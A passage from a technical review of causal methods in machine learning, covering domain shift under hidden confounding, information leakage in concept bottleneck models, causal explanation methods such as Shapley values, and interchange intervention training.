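| Best fit from X alone | 1.5X | 4.5 | 1.5 |
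| Best fit from X and W | 1.17X + 0.67W | 5.5 | 0.5 |

Predicting Y from the true causal effect works worst because it ignores the change in U. The fit from X alone does better because X correlates with U, and W adds more information about U although it causes nothing. The theorem's guarantee does not apply here because a hidden cause of Y changed in the new domain, and there was no intervention on X.

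The opposite happens if U keeps its old mean but a change in how W is measured adds 3 to every reading in the new domain. The predictor with W is then wrong by 2 on average, while the other two have an average error of zero. Whether W belongs in the model depends on which of these changes is more likely.

In a simulation by Reddy and colleagues, Y increased with X within every domain, but hidden confounding led a model trained on the pooled data to learn that Y decreases with X. Giving the model summary statistics of X for each domain, such as its mean, let it learn the correct direction. Adding a proxy for the confounder improved its predictions further.

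Their evidence that this happens in the real tasks is weaker. They asked GPT-4o to suggest possible hidden confounders, and its suggestions are plausible guesses (state economic policy in the food-stamp data, for example). They also measured how much the relation between features and outcome changes across domains, using the information that the domain gives about the outcome once the features are known. They report 2.118 for food stamps, but a yes-or-no outcome can't contain more than one bit of information. Their other three measurements for the same data imply a value of 0.030 + 0.126 − 0.108 = 0.048. The same calculation gives between 0.02 and 0.42 for the eight datasets, so the relation probably does change, but far less than they report. Different eligibility rules could also cause such a change without any hidden confounder.

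One of their theorems is also too strong. It implies that under hidden confounding, the features are exactly as informative about the outcome in the pooled data as within a single domain. This fails when X and Y are both near-copies of U, and U varies across domains but barely within them. X then predicts Y almost perfectly in the pooled data and hardly at all within a domain. The explanation by proxies doesn't depend on this theorem, as the example with W shows.

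Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues repeat the theorem in *When Shifts Happen*, a set of slides that cites their 2026 conference paper *Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency*. They report that predictors that adapt to the confounder do better than methods that look for one relationship valid everywhere. Gnecco, Peters and colleagues (2023) are more optimistic about such relationships in *Boosted Control Functions*. They show that a suitable kind of invariance can allow a model to generalize under hidden confounding even when the data don't determine the true causal function. The robust predictor and the causal one may therefore be different functions.

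### Where the correct structure helps

*On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models* (Scherrer, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) provides the cleanest comparison in favor of causal structure. The researchers simulated systems of 10 or 20 variables and used a separate small network to predict each variable. The networks had the same design and differed mainly in their inputs, which were the variable's parents, its children, both, or all the other variables. The researchers then tested the networks on interventions that were not used in training.

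When training data were scarce, the networks restricted to parents beat the unrestricted ones. The advantage was larger in sparse graphs and in larger systems, where an unrestricted network has more irrelevant inputs. With about 1,000 training samples, the two kinds of network had similar average scores. Networks restricted to children did worse than those restricted to parents in every setting.

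The networks that used both parents and children had the best average score, which fits what Nastl and Hardt found. But they could go badly wrong when an intervention had set a variable's child from outside, because the child then no longer carried any information about the variable. Guessing bronchitis from breathlessness fails for the same reason after everyone has taken the drug. The networks restricted to parents kept their accuracy.

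Causal structure also made it easier to adapt. An intervention on one variable changes only the process that produces that variable, so a model that predicts each variable from its causal parents needs to update only one of its small networks. When Scherrer and colleagues retrained the models on a few samples collected after an intervention, retraining changed many parts of the unrestricted models that were still correct, and these models overfitted. All the restricted models adapted considerably faster, and those that used only parents were the fastest by a small margin.

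Pichler and Hartig (2023), in *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?*, simulated a medical case in which models predicted lung cancer from smoking and diet, with or without lung volume, a collider in their graph. On data like the training data, the models that included lung volume predicted better. In a simulated randomized trial, where lung volume no longer correlated with the treatment, the models without it predicted better because leaving out the collider had given them a more accurate estimate of smoking's effect.

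The choice of algorithm also mattered. Random forests, which hide some features at each step of training, tended to credit part of a cause's effect to features correlated with that cause. Neural networks trained without such techniques showed almost none of this bias when data were plentiful. A model given a correct list of features may therefore still learn the wrong effects.

Some evidence from real data is favorable. Kyono and van der Schaar used four public datasets, including bike rentals and exam results, and held out the highest or lowest 20% of one variable's values for testing. Choosing networks by their fit to a causal graph gave lower error on the held-out extremes than choosing them by validation error. But they filled gaps in these graphs with an algorithm run on the entire dataset, including the held-out part, which may have made the graphs look more useful than they would be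 in practice. They also report gains for a model that predicts how long heart-failure patients survive, trained on one group of patients and tested on groups from other places.

### Why the results differ

The simulations and the real tasks differ in the amount of data. A graph helps most when a model has too few examples to learn which inputs are irrelevant. The advantage Scherrer and colleagues found had mostly disappeared by 1,000 samples, while Reddy and colleagues could draw random subsets of 40,000 rows from their real datasets. With that much data, a good model can learn to ignore a useless feature without a graph.

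Simulations and real tasks also differ in how complete the list of causes is. A simulated graph contains every parent of the outcome, so leaving out the other features reduces accuracy only slightly under an intervention. An expert's list for a real task is always partial, so removing a non-causal feature may remove the only information about an unrecorded cause. In the colorectal cancer model, race may have provided such information by indicating how reliable people's reported family history was.

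Whether it helps to restrict a model to causal features probably depends most on the kind of shift. In the simulations where causal features do better, the experimenter directly sets a variable that the outcome normally affects, or selects people so that an old correlation disappears. When a model is moved from one state or hospital to another, many things usually change moderately, but features that are effects of the outcome remain useful. Diabetes still raises blood pressure in the new place, for example, so blood pressure still helps predict diabetes.

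*Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts* (2026) uses a causal graph to adjust the attention of models already trained on tabular data. On 144 simulated systems with a deliberate shift, the adjustment significantly improved predictions under intervention. On real patient data without an explicit shift, any change was within the noise. Favoring the outcome's direct and indirect causes worked better when the mechanisms changed, while favoring its Markov blanket (its parents, its children and its children's other parents) worked better when only the distribution of the inputs changed.

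Nastl and Hardt accept that causal methods may work elsewhere. They cite two medical tasks where earlier research suggests a benefit: predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospitals, and predicting hospital deaths after a change in the clinical record system. Both tasks give a specific reason to expect that a correlation in the training data will break. Nastl and Hardt want advocates of causal methods to find real benchmarks where the methods succeed. That is a reasonable demand for forecasts that nobody acts on, but less reasonable when the forecast itself changes the features. Suppose a clinic uses a model that diagnoses bronchitis from breathlessness, and patients then start taking a drug for breathlessness before their appointments. Using the model has caused the shift, so no test on past data will include it.

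## Can a network satisfy the imposed structure and still use other information?

A hard constraint can keep a forbidden variable out of a network, but it doesn't control what information the network encodes in the variables it may use. This matters for concept bottleneck models, which compute their answer only from concepts that people have named. They usually take in an image and give each concept a score. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) describes an early example in which the input is a knee X-ray, the concepts include bone spurs and the space in the joint, and the output is a severity grade.

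The imposed graph is image → concepts → decision. It makes the concepts mediators, so the image x should add nothing about the label y once the concepts c are known:

p(y | c, x) = p(y | c)

This fails whenever the label depends on something in the image that the concept list omits. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) consider that the normal case in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, since a short list of concepts rarely covers everything relevant to a complex task.

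The decision layer usually receives a score for each concept rather than the concept itself, and the network can use the score's many decimal places to encode information that the concepts leave out. A decision based on the concepts themselves could not use this information. Leakage is information that reaches the output through a concept variable without being part of that concept's meaning.

### How a score carries more than its concept

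Under an invented rule, a mole needs a biopsy if it has at least two of three features: large size, dark color and a ragged border. Suppose each feature occurs in half of all moles, independently of the others, and the designers name size and color as concepts but forget the border.

Someone who knows only a mole's true size and color can be right at most 75% of the time. Half of all moles are either both large and dark or neither, and for these, size and color determine the answer. For the other half, the answer depends on the border, so a guess without it is right half the time.

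A trained network can do better by also encoding the border in the size score. Suppose it gives dark moles a color score of 0.8 and pale ones 0.1. It gives large moles a size score of 0.9 if the border is ragged and 0.8 if it is smooth, and small moles 0.2 if ragged and 0.1 if smooth. Every concept is correct if you read a score above 0.5 as "yes". But the decision layer can recommend a biopsy whenever the two scores add up to more than 0.95, which is right for every mole.

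A doctor looks at a mole that is large, pale and smooth, agrees that it is large, and increases the size score from 0.8 to 1. This raises the sum from 0.9 to 1.1, and the model recommends a biopsy the patient doesn't need.

| Mole | Border | Needs a biopsy? | Sum of scores | Sum after setting size to 1 or 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| large, pale | ragged | yes | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| large, pale | smooth | no | 0.9 | 1.1 |
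| small, dark | ragged | yes | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| small, dark | smooth | no | 0.9 | 0.8 |

If the doctor does this for every mole, accuracy falls from 100% to 75%, although every correction was true. (Researchers often replace a score with the 5th or 95th percentile of its usual values instead of 0 or 1. Here those are 0.1 and 0.9, and accuracy still falls to 75%, because the decision layer treats a size score of 0.9 as a sign of a ragged border.)

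The usual training method encourages this because it minimizes the error in the decision plus λ times the error in the concept scores. Shifting a score from 0.9 to 0.8 adds little to the concept error, while using the border raises decision accuracy from 75% to 100%. As Almudévar and colleagues point out, the concept term makes each score predict its concept but doesn't remove other information from it. In the extreme, a single score could encode the entire image. Training the decision layer separately, on the true concepts, removes this incentive, and the mole model would then get 75%.

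### Measuring leakage

One measure compares the model with the best that anybody could do from the true concepts. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, define it as

Λ = max(model's accuracy − best accuracy from the true concepts, 0)

For the moles, Λ is 25 percentage points. Kalampalikis and colleagues also measured Λ on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten equally common classes, using eight concepts such as "tops" and "shoes". The concepts identify trousers, dresses, coats and bags, but they can't separate T-shirts, pullovers and shirts, which are all tops, or sandals, sneakers and ankle boots, which are all shoes. The best strategy from the concepts alone is to guess one class in each group of three, which gives 60% accuracy. An ordinary concept bottleneck model got 91.2%, so Λ was 31 points.

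Λ can be zero even when a model uses a lot of unnamed information. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) trained models to identify 200 bird species using 22 named concepts, reduced from 112. A simple classifier given the true concepts was 84.9% accurate. Their own model, which also has an unnamed pathway, reached only 68.2% because it mispredicted some concepts. When they corrected all of these errors, its accuracy rose above 90%, which the named concepts alone could not explain.

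Almudévar and colleagues look inside the scores. They take a factor N that the designers left out and compute

I(N ; Z | C) / H(N)

where Z stands for the scores, C for the true concepts, and H(N) for the total uncertainty about N. This is the share of the uncertainty about N that the scores remove for somebody who already knows the true concepts. For the mole's border it would be 100%. In ordinary concept bottleneck models it was 28% on MPI3D (images of objects on a robot arm), about 18% on CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles), and under 4% on a set of bird photographs and another of animals. Some of the leaked information was useless for the task. On Shapes3D, a set of computer-generated scenes, the scores removed 21% of the uncertainty about a factor that had nothing to do with the label.

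This measure has the opposite limitation, since it detects only the factors that someone thinks to test. In one Shapes3D experiment, the scores removed just 2.5% of the uncertainty about the omitted factors, but the model identified the object's shape every time. Models that based their decisions on yes-or-no concepts were right about 30% of the time. The network had probably encoded the shape itself in the scores.

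### What different designs do with the missing information

Soft concepts are scores between 0 and 1, like those in the mole example. Hard concepts are rounded to yes or no before they reach the decision layer, which removes the decimal places. Hard concepts can still leak information in principle. A mole network could output "large" whenever a biopsy is the right decision, but it would then be wrong about the size of a quarter of all moles, and anyone checking the concepts would notice.

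Rounding also removes legitimate information, because the decimals in a score can carry uncertainty as well as leakage. A score of 0.6 may reflect uncertainty about whether a bird's wing is black, and a decision layer can make good use of that.

Other designs let the missing information through on purpose. Concept embedding models represent each concept by a long list of numbers instead of one score. A side channel passes unnamed features to the decision layer alongside the concepts. A residual connection makes a second prediction directly from the network's internal features and adds it to the concept-based prediction.

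| Design | Where the missing information goes | Accuracy on clothing, 8 concepts | Accuracy on birds, 22 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard concepts | nowhere | 52–58% | 48–49% |
| Soft concepts | exact values of the scores | 91% | not tested |
| Concept embeddings | the numbers for each concept | 69–92% | 65% |
| Concepts plus a side channel | unnamed features | 91–92% | 64–68% |
| Ordinary network, no concepts | anywhere | 93% | 65% |

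The clothing results are from Kalampalikis and colleagues, whose embedding models also had a graph among the concepts, and the bird results are from Marcou and colleagues. The 69% comes from an embedding model that learned its graph from the data, and its accuracy varied widely between runs. The two that were given a graph scored 91% and 92%. With all 112 bird concepts, which fully determine the species, every design scored between 69% and 72%. The choice of design matters mainly when the list of concepts is incomplete.

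On MPI3D, an ordinary concept bottleneck model predicted every concept and 99.9% of the labels correctly, while hard models got about 24% of the labels right. The ordinary model's decisions have almost nothing to do with its concepts, but its concept and label predictions don't reveal this.

(Sinha and Zhang write that hard concepts leak *more* than soft ones, citing a 2021 paper by Mahinpei and colleagues. Other researchers cite the same paper for the opposite, and these accuracies support them.)

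### What happens when people correct the concepts

One of the main reasons for building these models is that a person can correct a concept. Researchers call this correction a concept intervention. It is an intervention in the sense used so far, except that it sets a variable in the model rather than in the world. Researchers simulate the person by inserting the true concept labels, so their results assume that the person never makes a mistake.

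Correcting a soft concept can overwrite leaked information, as it did for the moles. On the clothing images, the ordinary model's accuracy fell from 91% towards 60% as Kalampalikis and colleagues corrected more of its concepts. Almudévar and colleagues also found that correcting many concepts could increase the errors of ordinary concept models. On the animal photographs, where there was little leakage, all the designs responded almost identically to corrections.

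When a model has a large side channel, correcting its concepts may not change its output. Marcou and colleagues gave their bird model 500 unnamed features, and without special training its accuracy hardly changed no matter how many concepts they corrected. The model still predicted the concepts about as well as before, but it could make its final predictions without them.

Hard models usually improve with corrections, but they can't pass the limit set by the list of concepts.

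### Is leakage always bad?

Almudévar and colleagues want to remove this leakage. They add a penalty that makes each score predictable from its concept alone, by pulling the internal scores of all large moles towards one fixed value and those of all small moles towards another. A weight γ sets the strength of the pull. On MPI3D, a high γ reduced measured leakage to zero and accuracy from 99.9% to 24.9%. They don't see the lost accuracy as a drawback, since it came from information the model wasn't supposed to use.

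The penalty reduced leakage less on photographs. With the highest γ, measured leakage on CIFAR-10 fell from 18.5% to 17.6%, while accuracy fell by about three points. The researchers acknowledge that removing leakage completely is difficult with such varied images. When people corrected only some of the concepts, low and medium values of γ gave the best response, so some of the benefit doesn't require removing all the leakage.

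Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that incomplete lists are the normal case and that a model without leakage will then be too inaccurate to use. The paper proposes to aim for "benign" leakage. It divides the model's representation into a part that corrections change and a residual part R that they leave alone, and sets two conditions:

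- Sufficiency: R contains all the information about the label that the image has and the named concepts lack, so that I(Y ; R | C) ≈ I(Y ; X | C).
- Localization: what each concept contributes to predicting the label is in the part that a correction changes.

A side channel that recorded only the mole's border would meet both. Correcting the size would then leave the border intact, and accuracy would stay at 100%.

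To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss that measures the error in the decision after all the concepts have been corrected to their true values. This term directly rewards sufficiency. Localization is supposed to follow because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, and reading a concept from where the correction puts it is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere. This explanation is a hypothesis, but an experiment supports it. A network that received concept labels only through these corrections still learned to represent the concepts in the units that the corrections changed.

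The main test was identifying bird species, with 22 concepts and a side channel of 500 features. The leaky model identified 73.3% of the birds and the non-leaky one 47.6%, though both predicted the concepts about equally well. The leaky model also had higher accuracy when averaged over all stages of correction, from no concepts corrected to all 22. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five inputs with the largest weights in the two models' decision layers. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, compared with 4.5 for two non-leaky models that differed only in their random starting point. Without the new training term, the overlap was 2.0.

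This is good evidence that the leaky model uses the named concepts in much the same way as the strict one. It doesn't show what the other 500 features contain, which account for most of the 26-point gap. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a strict model's explanation is also partial when concepts are missing, and that people still find partial explanations useful. That is fair, but the strict model's explanation omits only facts about the world, while the leaky model's also omits some of the information the model uses to make its predictions.

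In October 2026, Espinosa Zarlenga and four colleagues showed that the two conditions aren't enough. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proves that a correction can do any amount of harm even if localization holds exactly and sufficiency fails by only an arbitrarily small amount.

The proof uses a named concept C and an unnamed factor U, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. Suppose the outcome is Y = C + 10U and the network gets C wrong 1% of the time. Its side channel stores whether U differs from the predicted value of C, rather than U itself, and the decision layer works out U by combining this with the predicted C.

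Suppose C and U are both 1, so Y is 11, and the network wrongly predicts C = 0. The side channel records "differs", so the decision layer computes U = 1 and predicts 10, which is off by 1. A person then corrects C to 1. The side channel still records "differs", so the decision layer computes U = 0 and predicts 1, which is off by 10. Over all cases, correcting C raises the average squared error from 0.01 to 1. Yet the side channel supplies 0.92 of the 1 bit that the named concept lacks, so it comes close to satisfying sufficiency.

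In this small example, Espinosa Zarlenga's training term would fix the problem, because a side channel that stores U itself produces no error after the correction. But that term covers only the case in which a person corrects *every* concept, and a doctor with a hundred concepts on the screen will correct two or three.

Verghese and colleagues tested such partial corrections on birds, using 80 different lists of 50 concepts and 512 random orders of correction. With Espinosa Zarlenga's term, correcting all the concepts reduced the average loss slightly. Yet 91.2% of the sequences passed through a point at which the loss was higher than with no corrections at all. They then added a second penalty, for any single correction that increases the loss:

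max(loss after one more correction − loss before it, 0)

The second penalty reduced the share of harmful sequences from 91.2% to 51.4% and left accuracy at about 78%. The 91.2% figure overstates the harm, because a sequence counts as harmful however small the increase in loss. The largest increase in loss from partial corrections averaged 0.0054 before the second penalty and 0.0004 after it. In both simulations and bird data, harm was more common when the unnamed factors mattered more.

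The counterexample works because the side channel stays fixed while the concept changes. Marcou and colleagues model the concepts and the unnamed features as jointly Gaussian, so correcting a concept also shifts the features that vary with it. This approach, combined with training on corrected concepts, kept their bird model responsive to corrections even with 500 unnamed features. The shift depends on the correlations the model has learned, which may be too weak to change much.

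### Imposing a graph among the concepts as well

Kalampalikis and colleagues let designers specify which concepts may influence one another and which concepts each class may depend on. Masks on the network's weights enforce both restrictions. In their clothing graph, "clothes" leads to "tops", and "tops" leads to T-shirts, pullovers and shirts.

Arrows among the concepts did little on their own to stop leakage. Without a side channel, a model with only those arrows still got 90.3%, far above the limit of 60%. Forcing the concepts to be mutually exclusive brought this down to 67.6%, with large differences between runs. Restricting each class to its own concepts brought it to 57.3% and Λ to zero. When the prediction for each class can depend on every concept score, a tiny change in the "shoes" score can help separate a shirt from a T-shirt. After the restriction, predictions for the three kinds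 of top depend only on the "tops" score. The exact value of that score could in principle still distinguish the three classes, so the restriction does not guarantee that Λ will be zero in other experiments.

The strict graph lost a third of the accuracy because its concepts were incomplete. Adding a side channel restored accuracy to 92.4%. To keep the model from relying too much on that channel, the researchers randomly switched it off 90% of the time during training. The concepts then supplied about 80% of the model's predictive power by their measure. In the bird task, accuracy stayed nearly the same when they removed up to 55% of the concepts, and the side channel made up the difference. With only light regularization, the side channel supplied more than half of the predictive power once about 40% of the concepts were gone.

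A side channel can hide a missing arrow in the same way. Suppose the mole graph has no arrow from color to the decision. The network can still get both color and border through the side channel and be right every time. A doctor who corrects the color will then see no change in the decision, and the problem won't show up in the model's accuracy.

A model may make almost no use of even the arrows its designers include. When Kalampalikis and colleagues corrected "clothes" or "goods" and let the change pass down the graph, accuracy barely moved. This was partly due to numerical problems in passing the correction on, but they also suspect that each concept relied on its own features and hardly at all on its parents. That reliance may be why damaging the graph made so little difference in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*. On the clothing images, that paper's model got 92% where the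 concepts allow 60%, so much of its information reached its predictions some other way.

### Strict or loose?

When the list of concepts is incomplete, a strict structure visibly lowers accuracy. A loose structure keeps the accuracy, but its concept scores may carry information beyond the concepts they are named for, or may have little effect on the decision.

Which is worse depends on why the designers wanted the concepts. A side channel with training on partial corrections is a good trade-off if they want doctors to be able to give the model hints, but a bad one if they want to keep certain reasons out of the decision. To count as benign leakage, the extra information must help predict the label, but it need not be information the designers would allow. If race helps predict the label and the network can infer it from an image, a sufficient side channel will carry it.

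Designers can estimate part of the accuracy loss in advance by training a simple classifier on the true concept labels, as Kalampalikis and colleagues recommend. On the clothing images, this classifier gets 60%, against 93% for an unrestricted network, which is a clear sign of a large loss. A good result is less informative, because the hard models must first recognize the concepts in a photograph. With the 22 bird concepts, the classifier gets 84.9%, but the hard models get less than 50%.

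## How does a wrong graph distort explanations?

An explanation of a model's output can be about the world or about the model. Patients who ask why a model puts them at high risk usually want to know what causes the risk and what they could change. An auditor who asks whether a lender's model used race wants to know what the model computed. An accurate explanation of the model can be false about the world, as when a model has wrongly learned that a dietary supplement prevents a disease. A wrong graph can distort either kind of explanation, sometimes even when nobody has drawn a graph.

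### Reading every coefficient as an effect

Suppose that smoking raises blood pressure and that both damage the arteries. Every variable has a variance of 1, and every arrow in the graph has a strength of 0.5. To estimate the effect of blood pressure on artery damage, an analyst controls for smoking because it confounds the two. The regression coefficients for smoking and blood pressure are each 0.5.

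The figure for blood pressure is its true effect, but the figure for smoking covers only the damage it does with blood pressure held fixed. Smoking does another 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 by raising blood pressure, so its total effect is 0.75. Medical papers often print all the coefficients of a regression in their second table, where readers take each one for the same kind of effect. The epidemiologists Daniel Westreich and Sander Greenland named this mistake the Table 2 fallacy in 2013.

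A hidden variable can distort the explanation further. Suppose people with physically demanding jobs smoke more but have healthier arteries, and nobody recorded their jobs. Suppose also that the job affects blood pressure only through smoking. If the job's arrows have strengths of 0.5 and −0.5, smoking's coefficient falls to 0.25, a third of its total effect. The coefficient for blood pressure is still correct, because controlling for smoking blocks the path from the job to blood pressure.

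Anyone who reads both coefficients as total effects assumes the graph smoking → artery damage ← blood pressure, with no arrow between the two causes and no hidden common causes. The regression's fit doesn't show whether this graph is wrong. People can make the same mistake with importance scores from a neural network. Each question needs a separate analysis. An analyst who wants the total effect of smoking should leave blood pressure out of the regression and collect data on people's jobs.

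### Dividing the credit for a prediction

Shapley values are a standard way to explain a single prediction. The method reveals a person's features one at a time, records how much each one changes the expected prediction, and averages over the possible orders:

φ(i) = Σ_π w(π) × [ v(i and all features before it in π) − v(features before i in π) ]

Here π is an order of the features, w(π) is its weight, and v(S) is the model's expected prediction when only the features in S are known. Ordinary Shapley values give every order the same weight. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) lets the user choose the weights, for example by allowing only orders in which causes come before their effects.

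An example with two identical features shows how much this matters. In an invented dataset, half of the people are stressed, and exactly those people sleep badly. A model that uses only the sleep feature predicts a 30% chance of migraine for bad sleepers and 10% for everyone else. The average prediction is 20%, so the explanation for a stressed bad sleeper has to account for a difference of 10 percentage points.

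Learning the value of either feature, stress or bad sleep, raises the expected prediction from 20% to 30%. Learning the other then adds nothing, so whichever comes first gets all the credit. Ordinary Shapley values average the two orders and give each feature 5 percentage points. If the user draws stress → bad sleep, stress comes first and gets all 10 points, even though the model doesn't use it. Reversing the arrow gives all 10 to bad sleep, without any change to the model.

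Causal Shapley values, which Heskes and colleagues introduced in 2020, measure how the prediction changes when a feature's value is set from outside rather than observed. If stress causes bad sleep, making a person stressed raises the prediction, so stress gets some credit. Otherwise, making a person stressed changes neither their sleep nor the prediction.

| Method | Assumed structure | Credit to stress | Credit to bad sleep |
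|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, respecting correlations | none | 5 | 5 |
| Ordinary, ignoring correlations | none | 0 | 10 |
| Asymmetric | stress → bad sleep | 10 | 0 |
| Asymmetric | bad sleep → stress | 0 | 10 |
| Causal | stress → bad sleep | 5 | 5 |
| Causal | bad sleep → stress, or a hidden common cause | 0 | 10 |

In both graph-based methods, the user supplies a causal ordering and can leave several features in one group. According to *shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for these calculations, the causal version also requires the user to state whether hidden common causes affect each group. If stress and sleep are in the same group, stress's credit is either 5 or 0, depending on that answer.

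The version that ignores correlations fills in unknown features at random, regardless of the known ones. It needs no graph, and in this example it correctly shows that the model uses only sleep. But it tests the model on people who can't exist, such as Frye and colleagues' example of a husband who has never married.

Even with the right graph, the credit each feature gets depends on a choice the user makes. Frye and colleagues let the user favor root causes, by revealing causes first, or immediate causes, by revealing effects first. When two features are identical, switching between these options changes the credits exactly as reversing the arrow would. The credits always add up to 10 points, so checking the total won't reveal a wrong arrow.

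The choice also matters on real data. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value. When they put age, sex, native country and race before the other features, such as education, marital status and occupation, sex received the most credit of any feature, about 3 points of the model's 85% accuracy. Sex predicts a good deal about marital status, occupation and working hours, so it received the credit for what they had contributed. The ordering is hard to dispute, since occupation doesn't change a person's age or sex. But the larger value still describes how well sex predicts income and shouldn't be read as the effect of sex on income.

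Frye and colleagues also propose their method as a test for discrimination, in which sex may influence a prediction only through variables that people accept as legitimate reasons. If somebody wrongly accepts a variable that nearly duplicates sex, and it comes first in the order, sex will get almost no credit and the model will seem fair.

### Finding what broke

Engineers use causal graphs to explain failures. When a web service slows down, many measurements change at once. Root-cause analysis looks for the variables whose own mechanisms broke, rather than those that only pass on a change from elsewhere. Rahman, Lee and colleagues (2026) worked out in *Beyond Conditional Independence* how the result of this analysis changes when the graph has too few or too many links, where a link is either an arrow or a hidden common cause.

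If links are missing, the analysis finds all the true causes but may also include variables that are not causes. Suppose a server's memory use and response time both rise with visitor traffic, which nobody records, so high memory use goes with slow responses. Then a fault keeps memory use high all the time, while responses are still slow only when the site is busy. If the engineer's graph contains memory use → response time but no hidden common cause, the only explanation it allows for the changed relation is that the response mechanism broke too, so the engineer reports two faults instead of one.

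Extra links have the opposite effect. They usually do little harm to a predictor, but they can make the analysis return only some of the real causes. Suppose the memory fault happens at the same time as an unrelated disk fault, and the graph contains a false link from memory use to disk speed. If memory use has risen to levels never seen before, the data can't rule out that those levels slowed the disk. The memory fault is then enough to explain everything, and the analysis misses the disk fault.

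Both results assume that the true graph would identify the true causes uniquely, and that the wrong graph can still reproduce the normal data and the faulty data separately. A graph with too many links can always reproduce both, but one with too few sometimes can't. In that case no set of faults fits, and the engineer at least learns that the graph is wrong. With too many links there may also be several minimal explanations, and the theorem guarantees only that one of them consists entirely of true causes.

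Rahman and colleagues tested their own method on 100 simulated systems, each with six recorded variables, four hidden ones and three true causes. The method ranks the variables, and they counted how often the true causes took the top three places. With the correct graph, this happened in 88% of systems in one run and 84% in another. It happened in 84% when they added 50% more links, all false, and in 76% when they deleted half the links, which was still better than the best competing method's 65%. The score covers only the top three places, so it doesn't measure how many false alarms or omissions an engineer would face without knowing the number of faults.

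In *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness* (2024), Drenkow, Paul and colleagues used a graph to estimate the size of effects rather than to list causes. Their audit, CDRA, measures how much each imaging condition, such as noise or blur, lowers an image classifier's accuracy. The conditions influence one another. In dim light, for example, a photographer may choose a longer exposure, which adds blur, or a higher sensitivity, which adds noise. The graph determines which other conditions to control for when measuring the effect of one.

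One simulation used ten graphs, each with five conditions and about half of the possible arrows. Making one condition a step worse typically lowered a classifier's accuracy by about 5 points. With the correct graph, estimates of this drop were off by less than 1 point on average. Deleting four arrows increased the average error by about 0.4 points, while adding up to four false arrows increased it by at most 0.04.

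These estimates held up well partly because Drenkow and colleagues had measured every condition, so a false arrow only led to an unnecessary control. They didn't test graphs that left out a condition entirely, and all the images were simulated. When four arrows were missing, the added error varied by more than a point between estimates, so some estimates were worse than the average suggests. It makes sense that effect sizes suffer less than lists of causes, because omitting a weak link changes an effect estimate only slightly but can put a variable on the list that isn't a cause.

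### Training a network to follow a human causal model

Researchers can explain what a network computes by changing its internal state. One way is an interchange intervention, which runs the network on two inputs, a base and a source, and copies the state of one internal part from the source run into the base run. If that part corresponds to a variable in a human causal model, the network's output should match the causal model's output on the base input when that variable is set to its value from the source input. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps in which the two outputs match.

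Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, turned this test into a training method, interchange intervention training (IIT). The designers decide which part of the network should correspond to which variable, then minimize

Σ over pairs (base, source) of Loss( causal model's output after the swap, network's output after the swap )

If this loss reaches zero over all pairs, the human model is a *causal abstraction* of the network. This means intervening on a variable in the human model has the same effect on the output as the matching intervention on the network.

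Their smallest example is a network that should output "true" only if both of its inputs are true. Its two internal units are

h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂
h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.50x₂

and it outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1. It gets all four possible inputs right. In the human model, h₁ should stand for x₁ and h₂ for x₂. Take a base in which both inputs are true, so that h₂ is 0.55, and copy h₁ from a source in which only x₁ is true. Since x₁ is true in both runs, the output should stay "true". But h₁ drops from 0.50 to 0.45, the sum is exactly 1, and the output becomes "false". Six of the 32 possible swaps fail in this way, so the interchange accuracy is 81.25% even though the network never makes a mistake in ordinary use.

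One step of IIT repairs all six. The weights of 0.05 remain, so h₁ still contains a trace of x₂. A perfect match therefore proves that the swaps give the right outputs, but not that each part contains only its own variable, so the leakage seen in concept models can still be present.

In one task that Geiger and colleagues used, the top-left digit in a grid of four handwritten digits determines which of the other three is the answer. A 4, 5 or 6 points to the bottom left, for instance. If a designer writes this rule down incorrectly, a network that matches the human model on every pair of inputs must also give that model's ordinary answers, including the wrong ones, because copying a network's state into the same run changes nothing. If the network also trains on the correct answers, the two losses conflict and it has to give up some accuracy or some of the match, either of which would alert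 the designer.

An error that fits the data is harder to notice. In the chess example, the false graph chess → maths ability fits the data perfectly, and IIT could train a network to match it. The graph would then correctly explain the network, but the network would incorrectly predict what happens if every child has to play chess.

An incomplete human model leaves part of the computation unexplained. For example, if training matches only the top-left digit, the network can process the other three in any way that gives the right outputs. Geiger and colleagues tested IIT on three tasks, using causal models that captured the tasks correctly. IIT generalized better than data augmentation or training on several objectives at once, and its networks matched the causal models most closely.

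### Computation outside the matched parts

A network can match a human model on every test even if parts outside the match affect its decision. In a lending model, for example, the parts matched to income and debt might respond to swaps exactly as they should, while an unmatched part records the applicant's postcode and changes the decision for certain districts. If no test applicant lives in those districts, the match will be perfect. To find the problem, an auditor has to change the state of the unmatched part, for example by copying it from an applicant who does live in one of them.

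In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) tested how much such checks matter. They took ten systems with known correct explanations, made some of the explanations invalid, and scored them with more than thirty metrics. Only metrics based on interventions reliably distinguished the valid explanations from the invalid ones, and only if they also intervened on the parts that the explanation left out. Interchange accuracy doesn't intervene on those parts. It also checks only the final output, so the intermediate variables can behave incorrectly without lowering the score.

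### Can any network be made to match?

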